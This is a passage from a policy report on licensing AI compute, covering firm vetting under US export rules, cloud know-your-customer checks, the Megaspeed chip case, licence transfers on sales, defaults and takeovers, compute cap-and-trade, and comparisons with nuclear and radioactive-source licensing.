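Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies well behind the leaders. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies, but argue that the leaders would still need special supervision. They also suggest a mixed test, in which training one model with 10²⁶ operations, or with $100 million of compute, would bring the whole company under supervision. This test would cover the small firm in the table. A compute licence could do this more directly by setting its threshold in TPP and counting the chips a company rents as well as those it owns.

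### How an authority would vet and supervise a firm

The guidelines that BIS issued in January 2025 for approved data centres abroad contain the most detailed checklist for vetting companies that run AI chips. Neither the applicant nor any of its parents or subsidiaries could have ties, including joint research, to the foreign military and intelligence users named in export rules. The applicant had to report any shares or debts that gave a stake to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. For firms listed on a partner country's stock exchange, BIS would ignore stakes below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but it would add together the holdings of investors acting in concert.

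BIS would also examine the company's finances, any past breaches of technology-transfer rules, and any links between its senior managers and the governments of concern. Finances matter partly because an outsider can more easily buy or influence a company that is short of money. Staff with unescorted access to a data centre would need vetting. The annual cybersecurity certificate would have to come from an assessor with experience of the strictest American standard for government cloud services.

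A purely domestic authority would care less about foreign ownership and more about who answers for mistakes. It could require each licence holder to name a senior officer who signs its reports and faces a personal penalty for knowingly false ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing it, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. They also suggest that developers might be required to consult independent auditors before their riskiest decisions.

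Once a company was approved, the guidelines required it to report all its chips every February and August. The report covered parent companies and subsidiaries, and it listed chips that had failed, moved, gone missing or been transferred to a new owner. Suppose the example operator started a half-year with 24,000 chips, lost 600 to ordinary failures and bought 900 replacements. It should then have 24,300. If inspectors found 24,000, the operator would have to account for the missing 300. The check depends on accurate purchase figures, so the authority should get those from the manufacturer.

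The company also had to tell BIS if it stopped meeting any condition. BIS could withdraw the company's approval in one country or worldwide, refuse it more chips or seek other penalties under American law. These options are useful because many breaches, such as a late report, would not justify closing a company's whole business.

Even after careful vetting, one part of a government can approve a firm that another part distrusts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. A licensing law would have to state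 which lists disqualify a firm and what happens when a licensed firm is later added to one.

The supervisor could be a self-regulatory organisation instead of a government agency. Lawfare reports that American officials are considering one for AI, whose rules would legally bind every leading developer. A company could appeal against its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could recruit more easily than a government agency from the companies that employ most of the experts. Critics fear that the same companies would come to control it, so the supervising agency would need enough expertise to notice if they did.

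### What cloud providers know about their customers

A government can also make licensed firms supervise their own customers. Know-your-customer rules require a cloud provider to find out who is renting its chips and who owns those customers. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules. Under their proposal, providers would secure AI models and equipment, record how much compute each customer used, verify some of what customers reported, and cut off those who broke the law.

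Much of the evidence is already in the providers' billing systems. If the AI developer at site A rents 6,000 H100s for a month, the provider can calculate from the bill that the developer performed at most about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming the chips ran at peak speed throughout. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ would take more than six months. Records of how busy the chips were would give a closer estimate.

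Providers may also be able to tell what kind of work a customer is doing. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, whereas demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop reliable ways to tell training from ordinary use without reading customers' files, though they acknowledge the methods would have to withstand attempts at evasion.

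A provider cannot tell from this information what data the customer used, whether it carried out a required safety test or what the model is for. To find out, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a customer's work hidden even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope it could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this still needs research.

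Each provider sees only its own part of a customer's activity. If a developer rented 6,000 chips from one provider and 10,000 from another, neither would know the total. The authority could combine their reports if both identified the developer in the same way. It would also have to make resellers pass on their customers' names, because otherwise the operator's records would show only the cloud provider reselling the chips.

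The threat to privacy depends largely on who has to undergo the checks. Heim and colleagues would focus on customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which leaves out almost everyone who uses a cloud service. For the same reason, they expect only a limited effect on competition. But a compliance department would be a greater burden for small providers, which have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Some providers also train their own models, so the authority should stop them from using records from the checks to study their rivals. Heim and colleagues also warn that foreign public bodies could become less willing to buy from American providers, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules unless several governments acted together.

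The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, directed cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover domestic customers too. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider case by case whether to license sales of chips such as the H200 to China. One condition was that buyers check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

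### The AI Diffusion Rule's company authorisations

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt so far to control compute by approving companies. It required permission to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories. Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave suitable security assurances could have up to twice that amount, according to Hogan Lovells.

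A company with a universal authorisation could keep no more than 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one country outside the partner group, and no more than 25 per cent in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. A national authorisation gave each company a fixed allowance in each country, which was 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s, in the first quarter of 2025.

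The percentage limits favoured large companies, as the table shows for H100s.

| Chips the company owns | Most it could place in one country outside the group | Most it could place in all such countries |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 1,680 | 6,000 |
| 115,000 | 8,050 | 28,750 |
| 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 250,000 |

If the example operator were American and owned its chips, it would have needed about 115,000 in total to use this authorisation to put site B's 8,000 chips in Malaysia. A larger competitor could have opened an identical site next door. A Malaysian company with a national authorisation could have run all 24,000 chips there if its government had an agreement with the US government.

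The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) argued in its comments on the rule that universal authorisations seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies. Smaller companies could still have applied for ordinary licences under a country's cap, and each buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. But the association warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap, and that companies would apply early and for too much to block their rivals. It added that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. The association's members sell chips and would probably dislike any limit on exports, but the arithmetic supports their complaint about the treatment of smaller firms.

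Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the agency's description of its own rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

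Removing the rule from the published regulations took much longer. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the announcement had only started the process, so the rule remained there. GAO also decided that the instruction not to enforce the rule was a rule that Congress could review, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the old one for review, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

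Dropping the rule also left a gap in controls on remote use. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* warned in 2025 that no American export control would then restrict renting out compute. A company that had obtained its chips lawfully could let a developer in China train models on them. The Commerce Department addressed this about 18 months later, in its November 2026 rule.

### The Megaspeed case

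Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, shows what a government can miss when it does not vet firms before they buy. The company faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. The agents then heard from Nvidia's lawyers, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

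On 23 November 2026, about a year after the Justice Department took over, BIS put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods. Nvidia had not catalogued roughly 50,000 of the imported processors. If they were H100-class chips and a barred user had them for the year before the listing, they could have performed about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for six training runs at the threshold in SB 53. The missing entries may have an innocent explanation, but officials needed to find out much sooner.

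A licensing check would have examined Megaspeed before it bought the chips. Under the January 2025 guidelines, the company would have had to disclose its parents, significant Chinese shareholders and debts to Chinese companies. Officials could have asked who was paying for several billion dollars' worth of chips and which customers would rent them. They would also have looked into the company's managers. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Ordinary vetting might not have uncovered this, since the finding may have depended on secret intelligence.

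Even a perfect ownership check would not have shown where the chips were. Megaspeed could have had acceptable owners and still resold chips or rented them to a barred customer, so officials would also have needed to count the chips and see its customer records. The main advantage of a licence is that the company has to justify itself before it buys. A company facing a blacklist can keep buying while officials assemble a case against it. With a licence, officials could have refused the next shipment until Megaspeed had accounted for the previous one.

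### Shell companies and ultimate parents

A shell company exists legally but does little business of its own. If firms need a licence to hold more than 5,000 chips, five shell companies with 4,800 each could hold the example operator's entire fleet without a licence. An ultimate-parent test adds their chips together if the same company controls all five. To apply the test, the authority needs the names of the people and companies at the top of each ownership chain, and evidence that those names are correct.

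The result also depends on how the law measures ownership. Suppose a barred investor owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the operator. The investor's economic share of the operator is:

0.60 × 0.60 = 36 per cent

A barred investor might own 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of an operator. A law that multiplied the percentages would put the investor's stake in the operator at 36 per cent, so if it barred only holdings of 50 per cent or more, the operator could have a licence. American financial sanctions apply the 50 per cent test at each level instead. The holding company would count as barred because the investor owns at least half of it, and the operator would count as barred because the holding company owns at least half of the operator. This method follows control more closely, since someone with 60 per cent of the votes at each level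 can normally choose the operator's managers.

Lenders and customers can also influence a company without owning it. A lender may be able to take over an operator that misses a payment, or one tenant may provide most of the operator's income. BIS asked about debts and rights to acquire shares for this reason, but it would be hard to write a precise threshold for dependence on a customer. The authority would need to use some judgement and give applicants a way to challenge its decisions.

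A test based on headquarters needs to define the term, because a company might be registered in Singapore, have most of its managers in Shenzhen and belong mainly to American investment funds. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the AI Diffusion Rule did not define "headquartered" or give companies a way to confirm which country they belonged to. The rule's exemption for small shipments also treated the "ultimate consignee" as the buyer's ultimate parent, whereas other export rules use the term for the foreign party that receives the goods, so an exporter could have had to name two different companies under the same heading. The definition of "headquartered" still matters because the export rule now in force also includes a headquarters test.

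### Firms too important to lose a licence

The authority can credibly threaten to revoke a small firm's licence. The example operator has about 0.1 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, and most of its tenants could probably find capacity elsewhere within weeks. But if a cloud provider ran a third of a country's AI compute, no other provider would have room for its customers, which might include hospitals and government departments. The authority would therefore be very unlikely to close it down, and the provider would know this.

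The authority would do better with penalties it could use. It could forbid the provider to install more chips until it corrected the problem, which would hurt a growing company without interrupting existing tenants. It could also appoint an independent monitor or require the company to replace the responsible officer. For a serious breach, it might bring in an administrator to keep the data centres running. Large American banks already have to file plans for winding themselves up without causing a wider crisis, and the authority could ask the largest compute providers for similar plans.

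The licence conditions could make the problem worse. Smith warns that excessively complex rules might entrench a handful of powerful companies. If vetting cost every applicant $5 million, the example operator would pay about $208 per chip, while a company with a million chips would pay $5 per chip. Simpler conditions for smaller firms would narrow that difference and leave tenants with more alternative providers if the authority revoked a large provider's licence.

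## What happens to a licence when chips, sites or firms change hands

Compute can legally change hands when owners sell old chips, lenders seize equipment from borrowers who stop paying, or companies buy each other. The licence might then follow the compute, lapse, or continue only if the authority consents again. Lenders care about this as much as regulators do, because a chip is poor security for a loan if its next owner can't lawfully run it.

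### How companies pay for AI chips

A lender whose loan is secured on chips can seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying. The borrower is often a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold certain assets and the debt that paid for them. It buys the chips, leases them or sells their computing capacity to an AI developer, and repays the loan from the income.

The largest recent deal is for SpaceX, the rocket company that bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* describes a trust that buys Nvidia chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years. SpaceX must keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV*, which relays a CNBC report, puts the package at $44 billion and says that the trust passes the money to another company, which buys and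 leases out the chips. An authority issuing chip licences would need to read the contracts to find out whether the trust or the other company owns the chips.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, announced a loan of up to $8.5 billion in March 2026. Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) reports that a special-purpose company owns the chips and borrows the money, relying on a contract to supply capacity to Meta. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes a smaller European deal, in which the London company Nscale borrowed $1.4 billion against chips for customers who had already signed contracts. The table shows who would probably hold each kind of licence.

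| Deal | Chip licence | Site licence | Firm licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, $43–44 billion | The trust or the company it funds | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| CoreWeave, up to $8.5 billion | CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, the special-purpose company | CoreWeave | CoreWeave, and perhaps Meta as a large tenant |
| Nscale, $1.4 billion | Nscale, or a subsidiary that owns the chips | Nscale | Nscale |

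The contracts also determine who loses money if an operator loses its licence. SpaceX would apparently still owe rent on chips it could not use. Meta's payments depend on the promised capacity being available, so suspending CoreWeave's licence could leave the special-purpose company unable to repay its loan. A regulator could therefore unintentionally cause a default and a forced sale of the chips.

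Citi and JPMorgan have added wording on American export controls to a proposed $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, which operates in Malaysia, according to Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), an article based largely on Bloomberg's reporting. The wording could let the banks declare a default if they found a violation of those controls.

### Five changes and three kinds of licence

We assume that the example operator's leasing company holds the chip licences, because it owns the chips, and that the operator holds any site or firm licence. The table shows the result of each transfer if the authority vets the new licence holder but sets no other conditions.

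| Event | Chip licence | Site licence | Firm licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leasing company sells 2,000 used chips to a company elsewhere | Fresh consent, to name the buyer | Lapses for those chips; the buyer needs a licensed site | Lapses for those chips; the buyer needs its own licence |
| The operator moves 2,000 chips from site A to site B | Follows, with notice of the new address | Lapses for those chips at site A; fresh consent if site B's limit is too low | Follows |
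| The leasing company defaults and lenders seize the chips | Fresh consent, to name the lenders or their buyer | Follows while the operator runs the chips on site | Follows while the operator runs the chips |
| A foreign company buys the operator | Follows | Follows | Fresh consent |
| A tenant sublets its capacity | Follows | Follows | Follows, but a large subtenant needs its own licence |

### Sales and moves

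Second-hand sales are simplest to regulate under a chip licence, since the authority can vet the buyer before changing the register. But many sales leave the chips where they are. If the leasing company sold all 24,000 chips to another investor, officials would have to amend 24,000 chip licences, preferably in one batch. A site or firm licence would need no change, because the same operator would still run the same chips for the same tenants.

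Under a site licence, the authority also has to track how much capacity becomes available under the site's limit when chips leave. Suppose site A's licence allows 260 million TPP. If 2,000 of its 16,000 chips left, the operator could install about 2,400 new H100s without further approval. If the authority wanted to limit the growth of compute, it would have to lower the site's limit after each large sale.

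Moving chips from site A to site B affects the limits at both sites. If site B's limit were 130 million TPP, it would have room for only about 200 more H100s. Accepting 2,000 would take it to about 158 million, so the operator would need fresh consent. The authority should reduce site A's limit at the same time. Otherwise the operator could replace the chips that left site A and end up with 26,000 in total, having asked permission only to move some. The security cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centres would help inspectors notice an unreported move.

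Lenders have their own reasons to restrict where chips are moved. Tom's Hardware reports that some of SpaceX's lenders fear the company will put its leased chips in orbiting data centres, where nobody could reclaim them after a default. SpaceX says it will use them only on Earth, but it is unclear whether the signed contract requires this. Chips in orbit would be just as hard for inspectors to reach, so a ban on moving chips without consent could serve both the lenders and the authority.

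Landlords can force a move too. According to Freedom Bunker, DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, told its lenders in November 2026 that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity, enough to run roughly 13,000 to 18,000 H100s. Evicting Speedmatrix would bring the site into line with a site licence that barred such a tenant, but it would not determine where the chips went next. A chip licence would at least require their owner to report a new address.

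### When lenders seize the chips

Defaults are likely enough that a licensing law should plan for them. Kulp, in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, cites an estimate by the data company Credit Benchmark that a neocloud has a 4.8 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over five years would be:

1 − 0.952⁵ ≈ 22 per cent

The research firm Gartner expects four in five neoclouds to fail or find a buyer by the end of the decade. One of its analysts told Kulp that customers should expect the chips to survive, probably under a new owner or at a new price.

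In the example, the leasing company has stopped repaying its lenders even though the operator has paid its rent on time. Under a site or firm licence, the chips could keep running while the lenders collected the rent. Under a chip licence, the lenders would need approval as the new owner. If the chips had to stop for a 90-day review, the lost rent at $2 per chip-hour would be:

24,000 × 24 × 90 × $2 ≈ $104 million

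That is more than a tenth of what the chips cost new. The operator's tenants would also have to find other capacity, which an expert quoted by Kulp warns is now very difficult. It would be better to let the operator keep running the chips during the review and forbid the lenders to move or sell them.

A default by the operator itself would be harder to handle, because it holds the site or firm licence. The lenders could seize the chips but would have no right to run them. The loan agreement could therefore name a backup operator that the authority had already vetted. The site could then reopen in days or weeks, if the backup had enough staff and the landlord agreed.

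Lenders can also take control of chips without becoming their registered owner. If they seize the shares of the special-purpose company that owns the chips, the register will show the same company as before. Similarly, in an ordinary sale, a buyer can acquire the company that owns 24,000 chips without changing the registered owner of any of them. A chip licence therefore needs a rule for when the owner's ultimate parent company changes, even though the licence attaches to hardware.

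Loan documents may help regulators find chips. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* describes a Bloomberg report on a Shanghai company that offered a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a $14 million loan. The application included the rack's serial number, although shipping such a rack to China without an American licence is illegal. An authority could require lenders to check serial numbers against the register before accepting chips as security. Relying on lenders for more than that would be unwise, since their main concern is getting their money back.

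Many transfers may also happen at once. After the American export rule of November 2026, an unusually large number of used Nvidia B300 systems came up for sale, according to a market note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). Operators in Southeast Asia were apparently trying to reduce their exposure to the rule. If every sale had needed individual consent, the authority's queue would have been longest when sellers were most eager to close.

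### When another company buys the operator

A foreign company that bought the example operator could replace its managers, read its customer records and decide who got its capacity. The chip and site licences would still name the same companies, and an inspector would find nothing different in either building. Only a firm licence would cover the change of ownership without an extra clause. The authority should rule on the purchase before it happens, because a merger is hard to undo once the two companies have combined their staff and systems.

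Some rules make permission depend on a company's parent without mentioning transfers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes an exception in the American rules of January 2025 that let chips go without a licence to a company in an allied country if its headquarters or ultimate parent was also in an allied country. If a company from elsewhere had taken it over, later shipments could have lost the exception.

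Whether a firm licence needs fresh consent after a takeover depends on how the rules define control. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI (Isidore, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*). SpaceX became the managing member of xAI's holding company, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026). If the rules had defined control by the ultimate parent company, a firm licence would have needed fresh consent. Under a test based on the person in control, the authority might have treated the deal as an internal reorganisation, because Musk led both companies. Chip and site licences would have continued unless they had their own change-of-control clause.

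A licensing authority would still have had foreign ownership to review, because xAI's investors included the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX of Abu Dhabi, and SpaceX is a large American defence contractor. SpaceX paid in shares, so these investors presumably now own part of it. They have little voting power, since Musk holds 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). An authority that considered only votes would probably approve the deal quickly, while one concerned about access to technology would want to know what information the investors receive.

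SpaceX later renamed xAI SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). A new name should require only a notice to the authority. A new owner should require more than a notice, but the licence should not lapse automatically. Anthropic, a competing AI developer, rents compute from SpaceX for $15 billion a year under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. If someone bought SpaceX before then and its licence lapsed on the day of the sale, Anthropic would lose that capacity because of a deal it had no part in.

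### When a tenant sublets

Suppose the AI developer that rents 6,000 chips at site A through a cloud provider sublets 4,000 of them for three months. No chip moves and no company changes hands, so every licence stays in force. Yet if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the subtenant could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The operator is now two companies removed from the user.

A firm licence can cover sublet chips if it applies to users as well as owners. But with a threshold of 5,000 chips, a subtenant renting fewer would be exempt unless the authority also counted chips the subtenant rented elsewhere. Each company in the chain should therefore have to pass the subtenant's name and the size and dates of the sublet up to the operator. The authority could require new consent for very large sublets and accept notices for the rest.

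A regulator could not review every small deal, especially if compute became a traded commodity. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes auctions that would match customers who need an uninterrupted stretch of computing time with others who can split their work into pieces. The same chips might have several users in one day. It would be practical for the regulator to check companies before they joined the market, since reviewing each sale would defeat the market's purpose.

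### The cost of asking for consent

The economic argument for free transfer is that compute ends up with whoever can make best use of it. A developer that no longer needs its H100s can sell them to a university or start-up, and a lender can offer better terms if it knows it can sell the chips after a default. Chuang and Liu report in *Banks chase risky chip loans* that lenders in Asia already worry about political tensions and how to value chips over several years. Requiring consent for transfers, with no deadline for a decision, would give them another reason to charge more or refuse to lend.

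The November 2026 rule gives some idea of the effect. Freedom Bunker, again citing Bloomberg, reports that lenders paused a $480 million loan for chips intended to serve the Chinese company ByteDance. This was partly deliberate, since the rule aimed to restrict Chinese companies' access to such chips. But a cloud executive also complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence as the 90-day deadline approached. A clear procedure would have reduced that uncertainty without changing who could use the chips.

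Requiring consent can also favour companies that already have licences. Suppose lenders want to sell seized chips that must stay switched off until a licensed buyer takes over. A licensed company can buy them immediately, while a newcomer has to wait 90 days. At $2 an hour, each chip could lose up to $4,320 in rent during the wait, before any saving on electricity. The lenders would accept the newcomer's offer only if it was higher by about that amount. Over many sales, this would help established companies buy up the market's used chips at a discount.

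Free transfer would defeat the purpose of vetting, because a barred user could buy a licence from any approved company willing to sell. The sensible compromise is to let approved companies trade with each other if they notify the authority, and to require its consent when a newcomer takes control of a large amount of compute. The authority should also have a deadline for deciding and a way to keep chips running in the meantime. Automatically approving applications it had not answered by the deadline would be too risky during a wave of sales.

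### Capping compute and trading the permits

Some researchers would go further and let companies buy and sell the permission itself. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits the total amount of an activity, divides the total into allowances and lets companies trade them. The European Union has used this system for carbon emissions since 2005.

Proposals for AI differ in what they would cap. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) would cap the compute used for high-stakes training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would limit the compute used to run finished models, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies compete. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, Semafor reports. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher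 Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan would cap the production of compute and robots. The state would auction permits, which companies could trade freely, and pay the revenue to the public as a dividend, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

Suppose a regulator wants to reduce the compute used for large training runs by a fifth. Two firms, X and Y, used 3 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations last year. One way to divide the allowances is grandfathering, which bases each firm's share on its past use. Bornstein and Bedi write it as:

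A = γ × H

Here A is the firm's allowance, H is its past use and γ is the share that the regulator permits, in this case 0.8.

| | Firm X | Firm Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations last year | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Allowance this year | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations after trading | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Gain from the trade | $30 million | $30 million | $60 million |

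Firm X would earn an extra $120 million if it could use another 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Firm Y would lose $60 million by postponing a run of that size. If X pays Y $90 million for the allowances, each firm is $30 million better off than without the trade, and total compute stays under the cap.

Compute allowances are only partly comparable to carbon allowances, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations may be more dangerous than 40 runs of 10²⁵. A cap on total compute would let one firm buy every allowance and use them all on a single model. The regulator would therefore need a separate limit or safety review for each large run. It would also have to lower the cap regularly as algorithms improved.

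Christoph would adjust for risk by requiring fewer allowances from developers with stronger safeguards. If firm Y needed only half an allowance per operation, its remaining allowances would cover 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the two firms together could perform 5 × 10²⁶. This would reward safety work but also loosen the cap, so the regulator would have to trust the evaluations behind the discount. Christoph acknowledges other difficulties, such as deciding which runs are high-stakes and stopping developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold.

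National caps would be hard to negotiate. Plan A still lets compute production quadruple each year, and it caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, finds no obvious basis for dividing the caps between countries. Its main example is robots, where China leads. A limit per person would hurt China, while a limit based on how many robots each country already has would displease the United States. The two countries would probably swap positions on chips, where the United States leads.

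### Hoarding and the list of buyers

Grandfathering bases allowances on past use, so a new company gets none. A start-up that wanted to train a large model would have to buy allowances from X or Y, its future competitors. X might even pay $90 million for Y's spare allowances and leave them unused, if that kept out a rival that would otherwise take $200 million of X's profits.

If allowances expired after a year, X would have to pay again to keep the start-up out, but the start-up would get no help in the meantime. The regulator could also limit each ultimate parent's share, hold back some allowances for newcomers and auction any left unused after six months. It should be cautious about letting firms save allowances for later. Saving is useful in a carbon market, but in AI it would let a developer build up several years' worth for one very large training run.

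An auction would also give newcomers a fairer chance than free allocation, although rich companies could still outbid them. Bornstein and Bedi note that the leading carbon markets give away many allowances to discourage companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. AI developers could likewise threaten to move, but the threat would be weaker if several countries adopted the cap or if the regulator could stop developers from taking their chips abroad.

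A regulator cannot judge from price whether a buyer is trustworthy. A company under sanctions might outbid everyone else because it has no other lawful source of compute. Trading would therefore still require a list of approved buyers and checks on each buyer's ultimate parent. The American validated end-user programme is a partial model. BIS keeps a list of approved companies and can remove them, as it did with three in China in 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024).

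A trading scheme would need a rule for the allowances of a company that loses its approval. If the company could sell them to any approved firm, it might choose a friendly one that would run the same work on its behalf. The regulator should freeze the allowances on the day it withdraws approval and auction them itself. Any lender that had accepted them as security could then claim its share of the proceeds without receiving a right to use compute.

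## How licences for nuclear sites, radioactive sources, aircraft and drugs are attached

Governments have licensed dangerous objects, places and companies for decades, so there is a record of what happens when licence holders sell their businesses, lose dangerous items or break the rules. Britain ties a nuclear licence to both a company and a site. The United States licenses the users of radioactive material and tracks only their most dangerous sources by serial number. It certifies each aircraft separately from the airline that flies it, and registers each location of a drug business separately.

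| Permission | What it names | Who answers for it | Transfer | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear site licence | One company and one site | The company | Never | Site inspectors, and approval before each major stage |
| US radioactive materials licence | The user, the places of use and the maximum quantity | The user | With written consent | Inspections, plus serial-number tracking of the most dangerous items |
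| US aircraft registration | One aircraft and its owner | The owner | Ends on sale | Renewal every seven years |
| US airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | The owner or operator | Passes to the buyer | Maintenance records and inspections |
| US airline authority | The airline | The airline | With government approval | Reviews of finances, managers and safety |
| US controlled-drug registration | One business at one location | The business | With written consent | Inspections, records and sales reports |

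### Nuclear sites in Britain

Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a body corporate, such as a company, can hold a nuclear site licence, and it cannot transfer the licence. Each licence covers a defined site. Two installations close together can count as one site even if a public road runs between them, according to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR can remove land from a licence, but an operator needs a new licence to enlarge its site, as ONR's *Relicensing* explains. It also needs a new licence to install a kind of facility that the current one does not cover.

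These rules concentrate responsibility in one company. A company with a parent must show that it is still the "controlling mind" on the site. The licensed company must also own or lease the land until the site is clean, which for a power reactor could take several hundred years. A compute licence on this model could allow the example operator to lease its chips, provided the leasing company had no say in how the operator ran them.

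A company that wants to take over a nuclear site has to apply for its own licence. ONR expects it to keep most of the existing staff at first. The old licence ends when the new one begins, so somebody is always responsible for the site. The review can take a few months for a simple change and well over a year for a complicated one.

If an investor buys shares in the licence holder, the holder is still the same company. Licence holders and tenants on their sites must therefore tell the regulator within ten days of learning that 5 per cent or more of their ownership is changing hands. They must also report smaller stakes that let the new shareholder appoint a director.

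A typical nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions, most of which set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. The regulator also sets hold points, at which the operator must stop and get permission to continue. Typical hold points come before pouring the first safety-related concrete and before bringing in nuclear fuel. A compute authority could set a hold point before an operator links two data centres.

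The regulator can punish a licence holder without closing the site. Sellafield Ltd runs Britain's largest nuclear site, which stores much of the country's radioactive waste. In October 2024 a court fined the company £332,500 after it pleaded guilty to cyber-security offences committed between 2019 and 2023. Revoking its licence would have made little sense, because the same staff would still have had to look after the waste. An authority that closed a data centre would not have this problem, since AI chips are harmless when switched off.

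### Radioactive sources in the United States

A radioactive source is a small amount of radioactive material, usually sealed in a capsule. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, and engineers use them to look for cracks in pipes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses their users, except in 40 states that issue the licences themselves under agreements with the NRC. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System*, a licence typically sets the maximum quantity a user may hold but does not list individual sources.

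The serial numbers are in a separate database. The rule in Federal Register (2006) made manufacturers give a unique number to each source in categories 1 and 2, the most dangerous of five international categories, and made licence holders report what happened to each source. When a source changes hands, the sender and the recipient must each report it by the end of the next business day. Every January, each licence holder must compare its stock with the database and correct any differences, under the current rule in eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*. In October 2024 the database covered about 1,400 licence holders and more than 77,000 sources, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources*.

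The database records who has a source more reliably than where it is. A company that lends a source to another licence holder for a day must report the loan, but it need not report moving one between two locations on the same licence. The NRC only encourages it to update the address if the move is for an extended period. Under the same rule, the example operator could move all 8,000 chips from site B to site A without reporting it. A chip register meant to help inspectors would need a stricter rule.

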